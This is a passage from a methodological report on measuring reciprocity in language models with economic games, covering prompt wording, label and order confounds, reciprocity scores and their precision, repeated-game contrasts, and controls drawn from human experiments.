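The first three scripts in the table share much of this advantage because their moves don't depend on the model's. "Always cooperate" and "defect once" differ only in round 1, so comparing a model's later choices against the two shows the effect of a single defection. The scripts after the first three respond to the model's moves, so the model partly creates the history it later faces.

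This feedback can make a model that ignores its opponent look reciprocal. Suppose a model plays ten-round games against tit-for-tat, cooperating throughout half of the games and defecting throughout the other half, whatever its opponent does. In each game where it cooperates, it does so nine times after a cooperation by its opponent. In each game where it defects, it does so once after a cooperation (tit-for-tat's opening move) and eight times after a defection. Overall, it cooperates in 9 of every 10 rounds that follow a cooperation and in none of the rounds that follow a defection. This gap of 90 percentage points looks like strong reciprocity. If the model were instead told histories assigned at random, the expected gap would be zero.

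Live play between models has the same problem on both sides, since each player's moves shape the other's. Affonso paired 25 models with one another and ran five trials of each combination. Such games are the best guide to whether two particular models will end up cooperating, which a told history can't show, but they are weaker evidence of why a model cooperates. The weakness of told histories is that a model may respond differently to a described act than to a partner it has played with.

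### Labels and order

Like Akata and colleagues, Affonso uses neutral labels such as J and F, and also randomises them. Jung and colleagues call the options C and D, and their reputation prompt also names the prisoner's dilemma. Texts about this game commonly use C for "cooperate" and D for "defect", so a model may be repeating what it has read about the game.

Leng and Yuan's labels are neutral but create another problem. Person A chooses between A1 and A2, and the model between B1 and B2. Both players face the same payoffs under the same numbers, so A1 and B1 are either both generous or both selfish. A model that only repeated A's number would be generous after every good history and selfish after every bad one, and would get the highest possible reciprocity score. Running each scenario in both orders doesn't help, because both players' numbers swap together. Researchers can fix this by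 ordering the two players' options independently, or by leaving A's options unlabelled.

In the usual prisoner's dilemma, both players choose between the same two labels, so a model that copies its opponent's last label makes the same moves as one playing tit-for-tat after the first round. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to give each player a different pair of labels.

Trial order matters less with models than with people. If every trial starts from a new prompt, nothing carries over from earlier trials, so there is no learning or fatigue for shuffling to even out. Shuffling is still a sensible precaution, and Jung and colleagues do it for their reputation trials.

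### Goals and the end of the game

A prompt can also set a goal for the model. Jung and colleagues tell the model to maximise its total score in their repeated game, and Tewolde and colleagues tell it to maximise its own points. These instructions suit a study of strategy, but a model that follows them has no reason to return a favour unless doing so raises its own score. Leng and Yuan's main prompts mention payment but set no goal, so they are better suited to measuring social preferences.

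Whether kindness earns a player more points depends largely on how the game ends. In Tewolde and colleagues' repeated games, each round has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, so a game lasts five rounds on average. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3. Against a grim-trigger opponent, a player who always cooperates can expect 2 × 5 = 10 points. A player who defects from the start gets 3 in the first round and can expect 1 × 4 from the rest, for a total of 7. A selfish player therefore has good reason to cooperate, so cooperation in this game is weak evidence of concern for the other player.

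When players know which round is last, future rewards can't explain cooperation in that round. Affonso states the number of rounds in the prompt, as do Jung and colleagues. Researchers have to check that the models received this information. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version that had described a hidden last round with a known upper limit, although the prompts had not told the models when the game would end. The revision therefore treats it as a game with an unknown end, where cooperation can be a selfish player's best choice. On this reading, cooperation rates of 89 to 95 percent through round 15 do not contradict selfish play.

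Even a single choice can bring later rewards if others will hear about it. In half of their reputation trials, Jung and colleagues tell the model that future opponents will see its choice, and in the other half they tell it that the choice is anonymous and leaves no record. The anonymous version measures reciprocity better because the model can't improve its reputation by being kind.

### One prompt in three versions

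The following prompt puts these decisions together. All three versions begin with the same text:

> You and Person A are taking part in an experiment. You will not meet, and neither of you will learn who the other is.

The history comes next and is the only part that changes.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Good history | Earlier, Person A chose between two splits. One gave each of you 400 points. The other gave Person A 600 points and you 200 points. Person A chose the split that gave each of you 400 points. |
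| Bad history | Earlier, Person A chose between two splits. One gave each of you 400 points. The other gave Person A 600 points and you 200 points. Person A chose the split that gave Person A 600 points and you 200 points. |
| No history | Person A has not made any decision in this experiment. |

All three versions end with the same choice:

> You now make the last decision in the experiment. Nobody else will see it. Option F gives you 400 points and Person A 400 points. Option J gives you 375 points and Person A 750 points. Answer with F or J only.

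The final choice uses payoffs from Charness and Rabin's experiments, where about half the people picked the generous option when there was no history. A model whose baseline leaves no room for the histories to change its choices would need other payoffs.

The payoffs also prevent copying from raising the reciprocity score. A model that imitated A's even split after the good history would choose F, the less generous option here, which would lower its score. A's options are unlabelled, so the model can't simply repeat the label of A's choice. Between runs, the researcher would randomise which letter goes with which split and, separately, the order of the splits in each part of the prompt.

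For indirect reciprocity, the history would describe the same choice, but with Person B receiving the points instead of the model. Both designs use the same no-history version as a baseline for separating a reward for kindness from a penalty for selfishness.

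## Turning choices into a reciprocity score

A reciprocity experiment produces a list of choices, some of which follow a good history and some a bad one. Leng and Yuan reduce this list to one number: the share of prosocial choices after good histories minus the share after bad ones. Take n scenarios. In the first, the model makes the prosocial choice in a share g₁ of runs after a good history and b₁ after a bad one, and so on up to gₙ and bₙ. Then

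reciprocity score = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n − (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)/n

Each of the 120 scenarios is run five times under each history, so each average covers 600 choices. Suppose a model makes the prosocial choice in 480 runs after A has helped and in 330 after A has done harm. The shares are 80 and 55 percent, so the score is 25 percentage points.

The score ranges from −100 to 100. A score of zero means the history made no difference on average, although the model may have rewarded help in some scenarios and done the opposite in others. Direct and indirect reciprocity use the same formula and differ only in whom A helped or harmed.

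The score depends on how researchers count missing answers. Suppose the model gave no clear choice in 30 of the 600 runs after harm. Counting these runs as not prosocial gives 330/600, or 55 percent. Dropping them gives 330/570, or about 58 percent, and the score falls from 25 to 22. If missing answers count as not prosocial, a model that becomes evasive after reading about bad treatment can look more reciprocal than it is, so researchers should report the number of missing answers under each history.

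### Reward and punishment

The same 25 points could come from a model that rewards kindness, one that penalises selfishness, or one that does both. A no-history control separates the two parts:

reward = share after a good history − share with no history

punishment = share with no history − share after a bad history

The two parts always add up to the reciprocity score because the no-history share cancels. If the model in the example makes the prosocial choice 75 percent of the time with no history, the reward is 80 − 75 = 5 points and the punishment is 75 − 55 = 20 points. If it makes that choice 60 percent of the time with no history, the reward is 20 points and the punishment is 5, and the score is still 25.

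The control must use the same 120 scenarios as the two histories, not the full baseline grid.

One part of the score can be negative even when the total is positive. In the Barcelona games described earlier, the score of 31 points is the sum of −10 for reward and 41 for punishment, so someone who saw only the total might wrongly conclude that kindness had been rewarded.

In their influencer case, Leng and Yuan compare good and bad histories with a baseline in which the influencer has never worked with the brand. They report each change as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much the answers vary). For GPT-4, earlier praise of the brand raised the commission by 0.84 standard deviations, and earlier criticism lowered it by 0.52. This unit is awkward for language models because a lower temperature usually makes answers more alike,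 so the same change in commission gives a larger d.

### Models with little room to change

A model that helps 75 percent of the time with no history can raise that rate by at most 25 points after a good history, but can lower it by up to 75 after a bad one. The model in the example raised its rate by 5 of the 25 possible points (20 percent) as reward and lowered it by 20 of the 75 (27 percent) as punishment. Its punishment is four times its reward in points but only slightly larger as a share of the possible change. Points are the better measure of how much A gains or loses, but they are a poor measure of which history affects the model more strongly.

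The problem is worst for a model that is almost always generous. If it makes the prosocial choice 98 percent of the time with no history, its reward cannot exceed 2 percentage points. Suppose a good history doubles the odds of a prosocial choice. A model that starts at 50 percent goes from odds of 1:1 to 2:1, so its share of prosocial choices rises to 67 percent, a reward of 17 points. The generous model goes from 49:1 to 98:1, so its share rises to 99 percent, a reward of 1 point.

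Comparing odds instead of percentages only partly solves the problem. The difference between 98 and 99 percent is only six answers in 600, and the odds are infinite for a model that always helps.

The same problem can occur when the average is moderate. At low temperature, a model might always help in 90 of the 120 scenarios and never help in the other 30. Its no-history rate would be 75 percent, but a history could only lower the rate in the first 90 scenarios and only raise it in the other 30. In either group, the history would have a visible effect only if it were strong enough to change a firm answer. Reporting how many scenarios have a no-history rate of 0 or 100 percent is therefore useful, as is adding payoffs at which the model's answers vary.

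### How precise the score is

Another set of runs would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance differences, and a 95 percent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the result. For the difference between two independent shares, p₁ and p₂, with n answers each,

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

If all 600 answers under each history count as independent, the standard error is √(0.16/600 + 0.2475/600) = 0.026. The interval is then about 5 points either way, so the score of 25 could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 30.

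But the five runs of a scenario use the same prompt, and at a temperature of 0.2 they will often give the same answer. If they always do, the other four runs add no information, so n is 120, the standard error rises to 0.058, and the interval widens to about 11 points either way. In general, the interval is √(1 + 4r) times as wide as it would be if the runs were independent, where r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With r = 0.5, it is about 9 points either way.

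Leng and Yuan account for this similarity elsewhere in their paper. When they train a program to predict the models' choices, they keep all runs with the same payoffs together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the program could do well just because its training data contained near-copies of the test cases.

Even 120 may be too high a count. The grid contains each pair of payoffs twice, with the labels swapped, so there are only 60 distinct choices. If the model ignores the labels, the two versions of each pair are also repeats, and the interval becomes about 16 points either way.

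These wider intervals apply when researchers want to generalise to other payoffs of the same kind. If they care only about the 120 scenarios in the grid, the choice of scenarios adds no uncertainty, and the score of a model that always answers a given prompt the same way has no sampling error.

**Pairing by scenario.** Every scenario appears after both a good and a bad history, but the calculations above treat the two sets of answers as unrelated samples. Help that requires little sacrifice, for example, is likely to be common after both histories. Researchers can account for this by calculating g − b within each scenario. The average of the 120 differences is the same score of 25 points, but its standard error depends only on how much the differences vary.

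Suppose all five runs of each prompt agree. The model then helps in 96 scenarios after a good history (80 percent) and in 66 after a bad one (55 percent). If those 66 are all among the 96, the scenarios divide as follows.

| Model's choices in the scenario | Number of scenarios | g − b |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial after both histories | 66 | 0 |
| Prosocial only after the good history | 30 | 1 |
| Prosocial after neither | 24 | 0 |

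The differences have a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the standard error is √(0.1875/120) = 0.040 and the interval is about 8 points either way instead of 11. Pairing narrows the interval less if some choices change in the opposite direction. If the model makes the prosocial choice only after the good history in 40 scenarios and only after the bad one in 10, the score is still 25 points, but the interval is almost 11 points either way.

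The two parts of the score are harder to measure than the total. With 120 independent, unpaired answers per history, the 20-point punishment has an interval of about ±12 points, so it is clearly above zero. The 5-point reward has an interval of about ±10 or 11 points, so it could easily be zero or negative. The errors are also linked, because both parts are measured against the no-history rate. If that rate is 3 points too high by chance, the reward comes out 3 points too low and the punishment 3 points too high.

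Comparing two scores takes even more data than estimating one. If a model's direct and indirect scores each have an interval of ±11 points and their errors are independent, the interval for the difference between them is about ±16 points. The true scores may therefore differ considerably even when the estimates look similar.

### Four probabilities for repeated games

In a repeated game, the model's next move may depend on both its own last move and the other player's. These two moves can combine in four ways, so researchers estimate four probabilities of cooperating. Below, the model's own move comes first, so p(CD) is the probability that the model cooperates after it cooperated and the other player defected.

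Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, use these probabilities to analyse ten-round prisoner's dilemmas between two copies of the same model. They define three contrasts, which can be written as

reciprocity = [p(CC) + p(DC)]/2 − [p(CD) + p(DD)]/2

persistence = [p(CC) + p(CD)]/2 − [p(DC) + p(DD)]/2

matching = [p(CC) + p(DD)]/2 − [p(CD) + p(DC)]/2

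The reciprocity contrast compares how often a player cooperates after its partner cooperated and after its partner defected, giving equal weight to the player's own two possible previous moves. Persistence compares how often the player cooperates after its own cooperation and after its own defection, giving equal weight to the partner's two possible previous moves. Matching measures whether the player cooperates more after both players made the same move than after they made different ones.

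For example, a player might cooperate with probability 0.9 after CC, 0.5 after CD, 0.4 after DC and 0.1 after DD. Its reciprocity is then (0.9 + 0.4)/2 − (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35. Its persistence is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 − (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45, and its matching is 0.05. This player responds to its partner's last move, but its own last move affects its next choice more.

The table compares this player with some simple rules.

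| Rule | p(CC) | p(CD) | p(DC) | p(DD) | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Repeat own last move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
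| Example player | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

"Always cooperate" has zero persistence, even though it makes the same move every round, because the contrast measures whether a player's own last move changes its next one. A player following this rule would cooperate even after defecting by accident.

Grim trigger stops cooperating after its partner defects once, yet half of its response is counted as persistence. After that defection, its own last move is always a defection once it has begun punishing, and it keeps defecting whatever the partner does. Persistence can therefore include a lasting reaction to something the partner did several rounds ago.

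### Why CD minus DC is misleading

Han and colleagues point out that p(CD) − p(DC), which some researchers use to measure reciprocity, always equals persistence minus reciprocity. The difference compares how often the player cooperates after the two states in which the players made different moves: CD, where the partner has just exploited the player, and DC, where the player has just exploited the partner. These researchers use it because a reciprocal player might be expected to cooperate less after CD.

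To see why, write out twice each contrast:

2 × persistence = p(CC) + p(CD) − p(DC) − p(DD)

2 × reciprocity = p(CC) − p(CD) + p(DC) − p(DD)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes p(CC) and p(DD) and leaves 2p(CD) − 2p(DC). Dividing by two gives

persistence − reciprocity = p(CD) − p(DC)

For the example player, both sides equal 0.1, so it cooperates slightly more often after being exploited (CD) than after exploiting its partner (DC). The shortcut makes this look like the opposite of reciprocity because the player's own move also differs between CD and DC. When the player's own last move is held fixed, its partner's cooperation raises its probability of cooperating by 0.4 if it cooperated and by 0.3 if it defected.

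### Sorting rounds by the partner's move alone

Affonso defines "reciprocation" as a model's rate of cooperation after its opponent cooperated, and "forgiveness" as its rate of cooperation after the opponent defected. Subtracting forgiveness from reciprocation gives a pooled index, which combines rounds regardless of the model's own earlier moves.

The pooled index depends on how often each of the model's own moves occurs alongside each of the partner's. In long games the two players' moves often become aligned. Suppose the example player had itself cooperated in 90 percent of the rounds in which its partner cooperated, but in only 20 percent of those in which its partner defected. Then

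cooperation after partner C = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85

cooperation after partner D = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18

The pooled index is 0.67, almost twice the reciprocity contrast of 0.35. Most of the extra 0.32 comes from persistence. The player had cooperated on its own last move 70 percentage points more often when its partner had also cooperated than when its partner had defected. Multiplying this difference of 0.7 by the persistence of 0.45 gives 0.315. Matching adds the remaining 0.005.

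The same problem largely explains the 90-point gap in the earlier example of a model that ignored tit-for-tat. CD never occurs in those games, so a researcher who tried to calculate all four probabilities would have no data for p(CD). The missing data would be a warning that the games cannot measure reciprocity.

Rare states also make the contrasts noisy. If the example player's partner cooperates half the time, the state DC makes up only 5 percent of rounds, or about one round in every two ten-round games, but the contrasts give p(DC) the same weight as each of the other three probabilities. Even if every round were treated as independent, DC would account for about 60 percent of the sampling variance in the reciprocity contrast.

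In their plots, Han and colleagues estimate the contrasts separately for each combination of model, language and payoff scale (the constant by which they multiplied every payoff in the game). They drop a combination if any of the four states occurs fewer than 30 times, which removes 38 of the 250. Their main finding held for cutoffs from 10 to 50.

### Persistence exceeded reciprocity in five models

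They found that persistence was larger than reciprocity in all five models in their main analysis. The last column below is the difference between the two, which equals p(CD) − p(DC).

| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
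| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Four of the five models have positive reciprocity, so they respond to their partners. The fifth, Qwen3, has negative reciprocity, meaning it cooperated somewhat less after its partner had cooperated. The misleading shortcut would make all five look as if they did the opposite of reciprocating.

Han and colleagues calculate intervals by resampling whole games, because the rounds within a game depend on one another, and so do the two players' moves. For each model, they draw 2,000 games at random from the 2,000 it played, allowing repeats, and recalculate the contrasts. They do this 4,000 times and take the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. The intervals for reciprocity and persistence extend only about 0.01 to 0.02 on either side of the estimate.

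A stricter check treats each set of ten games that differ only in payoff scale as a single unit. Claude's persistence is still larger on this check, but the interval for the difference, 0.001 to 0.092, barely excludes zero.

Another reason for caution, which resampling cannot address, is that the contrasts were estimated from games with different prompts. Han and colleagues told the models in some games that they were cooperative and in others that they were selfish, then pooled the games. Pooling players with different habits creates apparent persistence. Qwen3 cooperated in about 7 percent of rounds when the prompt called it cooperative and in 80 percent when the prompt called it selfish. A player that chose at random at these two rates, ignoring everything that had happened in the game, would cooperate 74 percent of the time after its own cooperation, because that cooperation makes it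 likely that the game has the "selfish" prompt. After its own defection, it would cooperate 20 percent of the time.

Such a player would appear to have a persistence of 0.54, compared with the 0.75 measured for Qwen3. Claude's cooperation differed by only about 20 points between the two instructions, so the same calculation gives about 0.04, but that is nearly as large as the difference between Claude's persistence and its reciprocity. Calculating the contrasts separately for each instruction and then averaging them would remove this effect. Gemini, Qwen3 and Grok would probably still show some difference between the two scores, because their gaps are large, but the order of Claude's scores could easily reverse.

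### The two SODE measures

Jung and colleagues use two other measures for the games against scripted opponents in *SODE*. The first is "regime discrimination", where a regime is a type of opponent:

regime discrimination = cooperation rate against generous opponents − cooperation rate against extortionate opponents

Unlike the pooled index, this measure is zero on average for a player that ignores its opponent, no matter how often the player repeats its own previous move. It is also zero for a player that always cooperates or always defects, so a low value has to be interpreted together with the overall cooperation rate.

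For players that do respond, the measure mixes reciprocity with persistence. The example player would eventually cooperate in 62.2 percent of rounds against the strong generous script and 26.5 percent against the strong extortionate one, a difference of about 36 points. A second player cooperates with probability 0.65 after its partner cooperates and 0.30 after its partner defects, regardless of its own last move. It has the same reciprocity of 0.35 but no persistence, and its rates would be 52.4 and 37.5 percent, a difference of about 15 points.

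Persistence increases the gap because each reaction carries over into later rounds. The scripted opponents also respond to the player, so when the player defects for a while, they cooperate less, which makes the player defect more.

The second measure is the "conditional cooperation drop":

conditional cooperation drop = p(CC) − p(CD)

The player has just cooperated in both states, so persistence cancels out, leaving the sum of reciprocity and matching. For the example player, this is 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40. Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift both score the maximum of 1, although they defect after CD for different reasons. Tit-for-tat copies its partner's defection, while win-stay, lose-shift changes its move because it earned nothing. The two strategies choose differently only in rounds that follow the player's own defection, which this measure excludes.

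The two measures can differ. Jung and colleagues' reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 0.29 on regime discrimination and 0.49 on the conditional cooperation drop. Pooling rounds from all opponents can also affect the drop, because CC and CD rounds come mostly from games with different opponents. If the example player faced the strong generous and strong extortionate scripts equally often, about 83 percent of its CC rounds would come from games with the generous script and 69 percent of its CD rounds from games with the extortionate one. A model that came to cooperate less with an extortionate opponent over many rounds would therefore show a larger drop, even if the latest defection had little effect on its choice.

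## Ruling out other explanations for a changed choice

A reciprocity score shows that the history changed a model's choices, but not why. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, use "reciprocity" only for behaviour that neither self-interest nor a concern about final payoffs can explain. By that standard, a model that treats a selfish partner worse may not be reciprocating, because it may be making up a loss or trying to secure better treatment later. With language models, the change may also come from a loaded word in the prompt or a misreading of what happened.

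### Evening up the totals

An earlier move often leaves one player with more points than the other. In the case that opened this report, A chose between giving each player 400 points and taking 600 for itself, leaving the model 200. Suppose the model chooses only to equalize its total points with A's over both rounds.

| A's first move | Totals if the model picks 400 each | Totals if the model takes 600 and leaves A 200 |
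|---|---|---|
| 400 each | A 800, model 800 | A 600, model 1,000 |
| 600 for A, 200 for the model | A 1,000, model 600 | A 800, model 800 |

This model shares after the generous move and takes the 600 after the greedy one, so it gets the highest possible reciprocity score even though it gives no weight to how A behaved. It would do the same in all 120 of Leng and Yuan's direct scenarios, because in each one only copying A's move with the roles reversed makes the totals equal.

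A player with this motive would react in the same way to a gap that nobody had caused. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, used this fact to separate the two motives in people. He ran three games with different groups of students at the University of Arizona:

- Game A is the usual trust game. Both players start with $10, and the experimenter triples whatever the first mover sends.
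- Game B takes away the second mover's decision. The first mover has the same choices as before but knows that nothing can come back.
- Game C takes away the first mover's decision. The experimenter gives each pair the balances that a pair in game A had reached after the first move, and the second mover decides how much to hand over.

Cox did not tell the players in game C that other people's choices had determined their balances. Players who knew this might have repaid their own partner for a stranger's generosity.

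Suppose a first mover in game A sends $5, leaving them with $5 and the second mover with $25. The matching pair in game C then starts with the same amounts. Three invented second movers show how to read the comparison.

| Second mover | Returns in game A | Returns in game C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Evens up the balances | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| Shares a little anyway, and more after a favour | $7 | $4 | $3 |

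Only the third player reciprocates, although the second returns the most. A player who equalizes the balances always returns twice the amount sent, so its returns rise with the first mover's generosity. This looks like gratitude if game A is the only evidence.

Second movers returned $4.94 on average in game A and $2.06 in game C, with 32 pairs in each. They therefore returned about two-fifths as much even when they had no favour to repay. Cox attributes the remaining $2.88 to reciprocity, but the statistical support is mixed. Comparing averages gave a p-value of 0.018 (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect), comparing ranks gave 0.061, and comparing the whole distributions showed no significant difference. The evidence for trust was stronger. First movers sent $5.97 on average in game A and $3.63 in game B, and the difference was significant in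 all three tests.

Later studies have replicated only the trust result. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, recruited people through an online job marketplace and did not replicate the second movers' reciprocity. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, got the same result with online participants in the United States. A model that returned equal amounts in games A and C would therefore not clearly differ from people.

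The comparison matters for any study that gives language models the trust game. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked 20 models to predict what share of the tripled money a second player would return, and treated a higher share as a sign of greater trustworthiness. People return about 37 percent on average. A player who only equalized the two players' balances would return two-thirds, whatever the first mover had sent, and would look far more trustworthy than the average person.

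Game C is easy to adapt for a model. The prompt would state that the experimenter gave Person A 600 points and the model 200, and that Person A has made no decision. A second version would start both players at 400. Suppose the model makes the prosocial choice in 80 percent of runs after A's good move and 55 percent after the bad one. Suppose also that when the experimenter sets the balances, the model makes that choice in 72 percent of runs with equal balances and 62 percent with unequal ones. Unequal balances would then account for 10 points of the 25-percentage-point difference, leaving 15 for reciprocity.

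### Outcomes that nobody intended

A more closely matched control keeps the same event but has chance decide it. Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, compared ordinary ultimatum offers with offers from a random device or an uninvolved third party. According to Cox, people rejected fewer offers from the device than ordinary offers. They rejected fewer or about as many from the third party, depending on how Blount collected the answers.

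*Testing theories of fairness* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2008) identifies two problems with Blount's experiment. People who faced a human proposer had to decide in both roles before learning which one they would play, while those who faced the random device did not. In one condition, Blount also told people that proposers existed, although the experimenters had made the offers.

Falk and colleagues then ran their own version with 112 students in Zurich. Players A and B each started with 12 points. A could take as many as 6 points from B or give B as many as 6, and the experimenters tripled any gift. B could then give points to A or spend points to punish A, who lost three points for each one B spent. In one group A chose the move, and in the other an experimenter rolled two dice in front of B to decide it.

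| First move | Average effect of B's response on A when A chose | When the dice chose |
|---|---|---|
| A takes 6 points | −8.09 | −1.43 |
| A gives 6 points, and B receives 18 | +6.55 | +1.39 |

For each extra point that A gave, B's response improved by about 1.2 points on average when A chose the move and by about 0.3 when dice determined it, so about a quarter of the reaction did not depend on anyone's intentions. Individuals differed, however. Thirty percent of B's never rewarded or punished moves determined by dice, while no B was entirely selfish when A chose.

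Falk and colleagues set the dice's probability of picking each move to match how often people had chosen it in an earlier experiment, and they told the B's in both groups these frequencies. Otherwise, B's might have resented a device that was more likely than a person to pick a bad outcome.

Falk and Fischbacher's theory puts both influences into one formula:

perceived kindness = intention factor × (own payoff − the other player's payoff)

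The intention factor is 1 when the other player acted on purpose and had a suitable alternative, and lower otherwise. The formula draws partly on a questionnaire in which 111 students rated divisions of 10 Swiss francs from −100 (most unkind) to +100 (most kind). When every division was possible, the students rated someone who kept 8 francs and gave them 2 at about −72. The rating was about −32 when this was the only division available, and −9 when every alternative would have given them even less.

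In Charness and Rabin's games, B's choice set both players' final payoffs, so B had no earlier payoff gap to correct. Their no-move version removes A's entire move, not just the intention behind it.

For a language model, the prompt could say that a coin toss picked between A's two splits and landed on the one that gave A 600 points and the model 200. This version keeps almost all the words and every number in the original history. It also keeps the same gap between the players' points, so it controls for inequality, and a researcher with room for only one extra control should probably choose it. The part of the score that depends on intention is the difference between good and bad histories when A chose, minus the same difference when the coin chose. To follow Falk and colleagues, both versions should state how often people picked each split in the past, and the coin's odds should match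 those rates.

### Investing in later rounds

A player may return a favour because it expects another one. Falk and Fischbacher don't count this kind of exchange as reciprocity. They cite a 1982 paper by Kreps and colleagues on how such exchange can arise even when a game has a fixed end.

The argument depends on uncertainty about the other player. For example, a selfish player might be in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). The player thinks its partner probably always defects, but sees a small chance that the partner follows grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects.

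| Selfish player's plan | Points against grim trigger | Points against a partner who always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in every round | 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Cooperate until round 9, defect in round 10, and stop cooperating early if the partner defects | 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 | 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 |

Starting with cooperation gains 18 points against grim trigger and loses 1 point against the other partner, so it raises the expected score whenever the chance of meeting grim trigger is above 1 in 19, or about 5 percent. Kreps and colleagues add that a selfish partner also has a reason to cooperate, because it gains from looking like a conditional cooperator. Two selfish players can then cooperate for most of the game, even though both know when it ends, and they will punish defections along the way.

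Even when the number of rounds is announced, only the last round measures social preferences without the influence of future rewards. The final-round test therefore compares choices in that round with earlier ones. For reciprocity, it uses the gap between the player's cooperation rate after its partner cooperated and its rate after its partner defected. Suppose this gap falls from 60 percentage points in the middle of the game (85 against 25 percent) to 25 points in the last round (45 against 20 percent). The 35 points that disappeared probably depended on future rewards. The remaining 25 can't be an investment in later rounds, but they may still have one of the other causes discussed here.

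Comparing the last round with earlier ones can mislead in several ways. A selfish player may stop cooperating a round or two before the end, so in a ten-round game, round 9 is a poor benchmark for round 10. A player may also cooperate in the last round because it is repeating its previous move, not because it is kind, so researchers should compare cases in which the player's own previous move was the same. A model may also not have noticed that the round is the last.

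Told histories can avoid some of these problems. A researcher could write one record of nine rounds and add "this is round 10 of 10" in half the runs and "this is round 10 of 20" in the rest. Both prompts describe the same behavior, so any difference in the model's response must come from the number of rounds left.

Hiding when the game will end keeps players from defecting early because they know the end is near, but it leaves open the possibility of a later reward in every round. A single choice with a partner the model will never meet again removes that reward, as long as nobody else learns of the choice. Cox kept his students' choices secret even from the experimenter by having them draw lettered keys from a box of sealed envelopes and later open matching mailboxes to collect their money. A model can't verify a promise of anonymity in this way, and a researcher can't be sure the promise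 affects the model's answer.

### Loaded words

A prompt that says "Person A helped you" contains a judgement as well as a fact. A model may give a friendly answer because "helped" usually comes before friendly text, whatever the payoffs were. If so, its reciprocity score would fall if the researcher replaced "helped you" with a plain statement of which split A chose.

Varying the words and the payoffs separately shows how much each contributes. The percentages below are invented shares of prosocial choices.

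| Wording | A's choice left the model 400 points | A's choice left the model 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| "Person A helped you" | 85% | 70% |
| "Person A hurt you" | 60% | 45% |

Changing the payoffs moves the answer by 15 points in each row, and changing the verb moves it by 25 in each column. A study that always paired "helped" with 400 and "hurt" with 200 would report a score of 40, 25 points of which come from the verb. Two of the four combinations sound odd, and a model might treat them as errors. A score based only on neutral wording is therefore the better main result, and the loaded versions can be used to check how sensitive it is to wording.

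### Misread rules and histories

A model that has misunderstood the game can still give an answer in the right format. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, therefore questioned three models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5) about the repeated prisoner's dilemma they were playing. The questions covered three topics:

| Topic | What the models had to answer |
|---|---|
| Rules | The lowest and highest payoffs in a round, the allowed actions, and the payoff from a given pair of actions |
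| Time | The current round, and what a player did and earned in a given earlier round |
| State of play | How often a player had chosen each action, and that player's total points |

Fontana and colleagues asked these questions in every round of three 100-round games against opponents that moved at random. Accuracy was between 80 and 100 percent on most questions. They had revised the prompt until Llama 2 answered well, and the other two models did well with the same prompt. An earlier prompt left out the players' running totals, so Llama 2 had to count moves and add up points itself, and its accuracy on questions about the state of play was much lower. Some of its apparent failures to follow the game were therefore arithmetic errors.

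An accuracy of 80 percent on a question with two possible answers can mean that a model worked out the answer only 60 percent of the time and guessed the rest. Random misreading usually makes a reciprocity score smaller. Suppose a model would help in 80 percent of runs after a good history and 40 percent after a bad one, but mistakes one history for the other in a fifth of its runs. Its observed rates are then 72 and 48 percent, and the score falls from 40 to 24. A consistent error can do more damage, because a model that always confused its own payoff with A's would misread generous choices as greedy ones, and its score could have the wrong sign.

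Correct answers show that a model can retrieve the facts when asked, but not that it uses them when it chooses. Falk and colleagues did not start their experiment until every student had answered all the control questions correctly. Researchers could do something similar with models by reporting separate scores for the scenarios in which the model answers all the questions correctly. They should ask the questions in a separate copy of the prompt so that the answers don't influence the choice.

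Fontana and colleagues used a second check to decide how many past rounds to show the model. They tried windows of different lengths against an opponent that always defects, reasoning that defecting is the only logical response once a model has recognised the pattern. This check is riskier because it treats one kind of behaviour as proof of understanding. A model that understood the game and cooperated anyway would fail, and choosing a window because the model defects can bias the results toward retaliation.

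### Controls in the language-model studies

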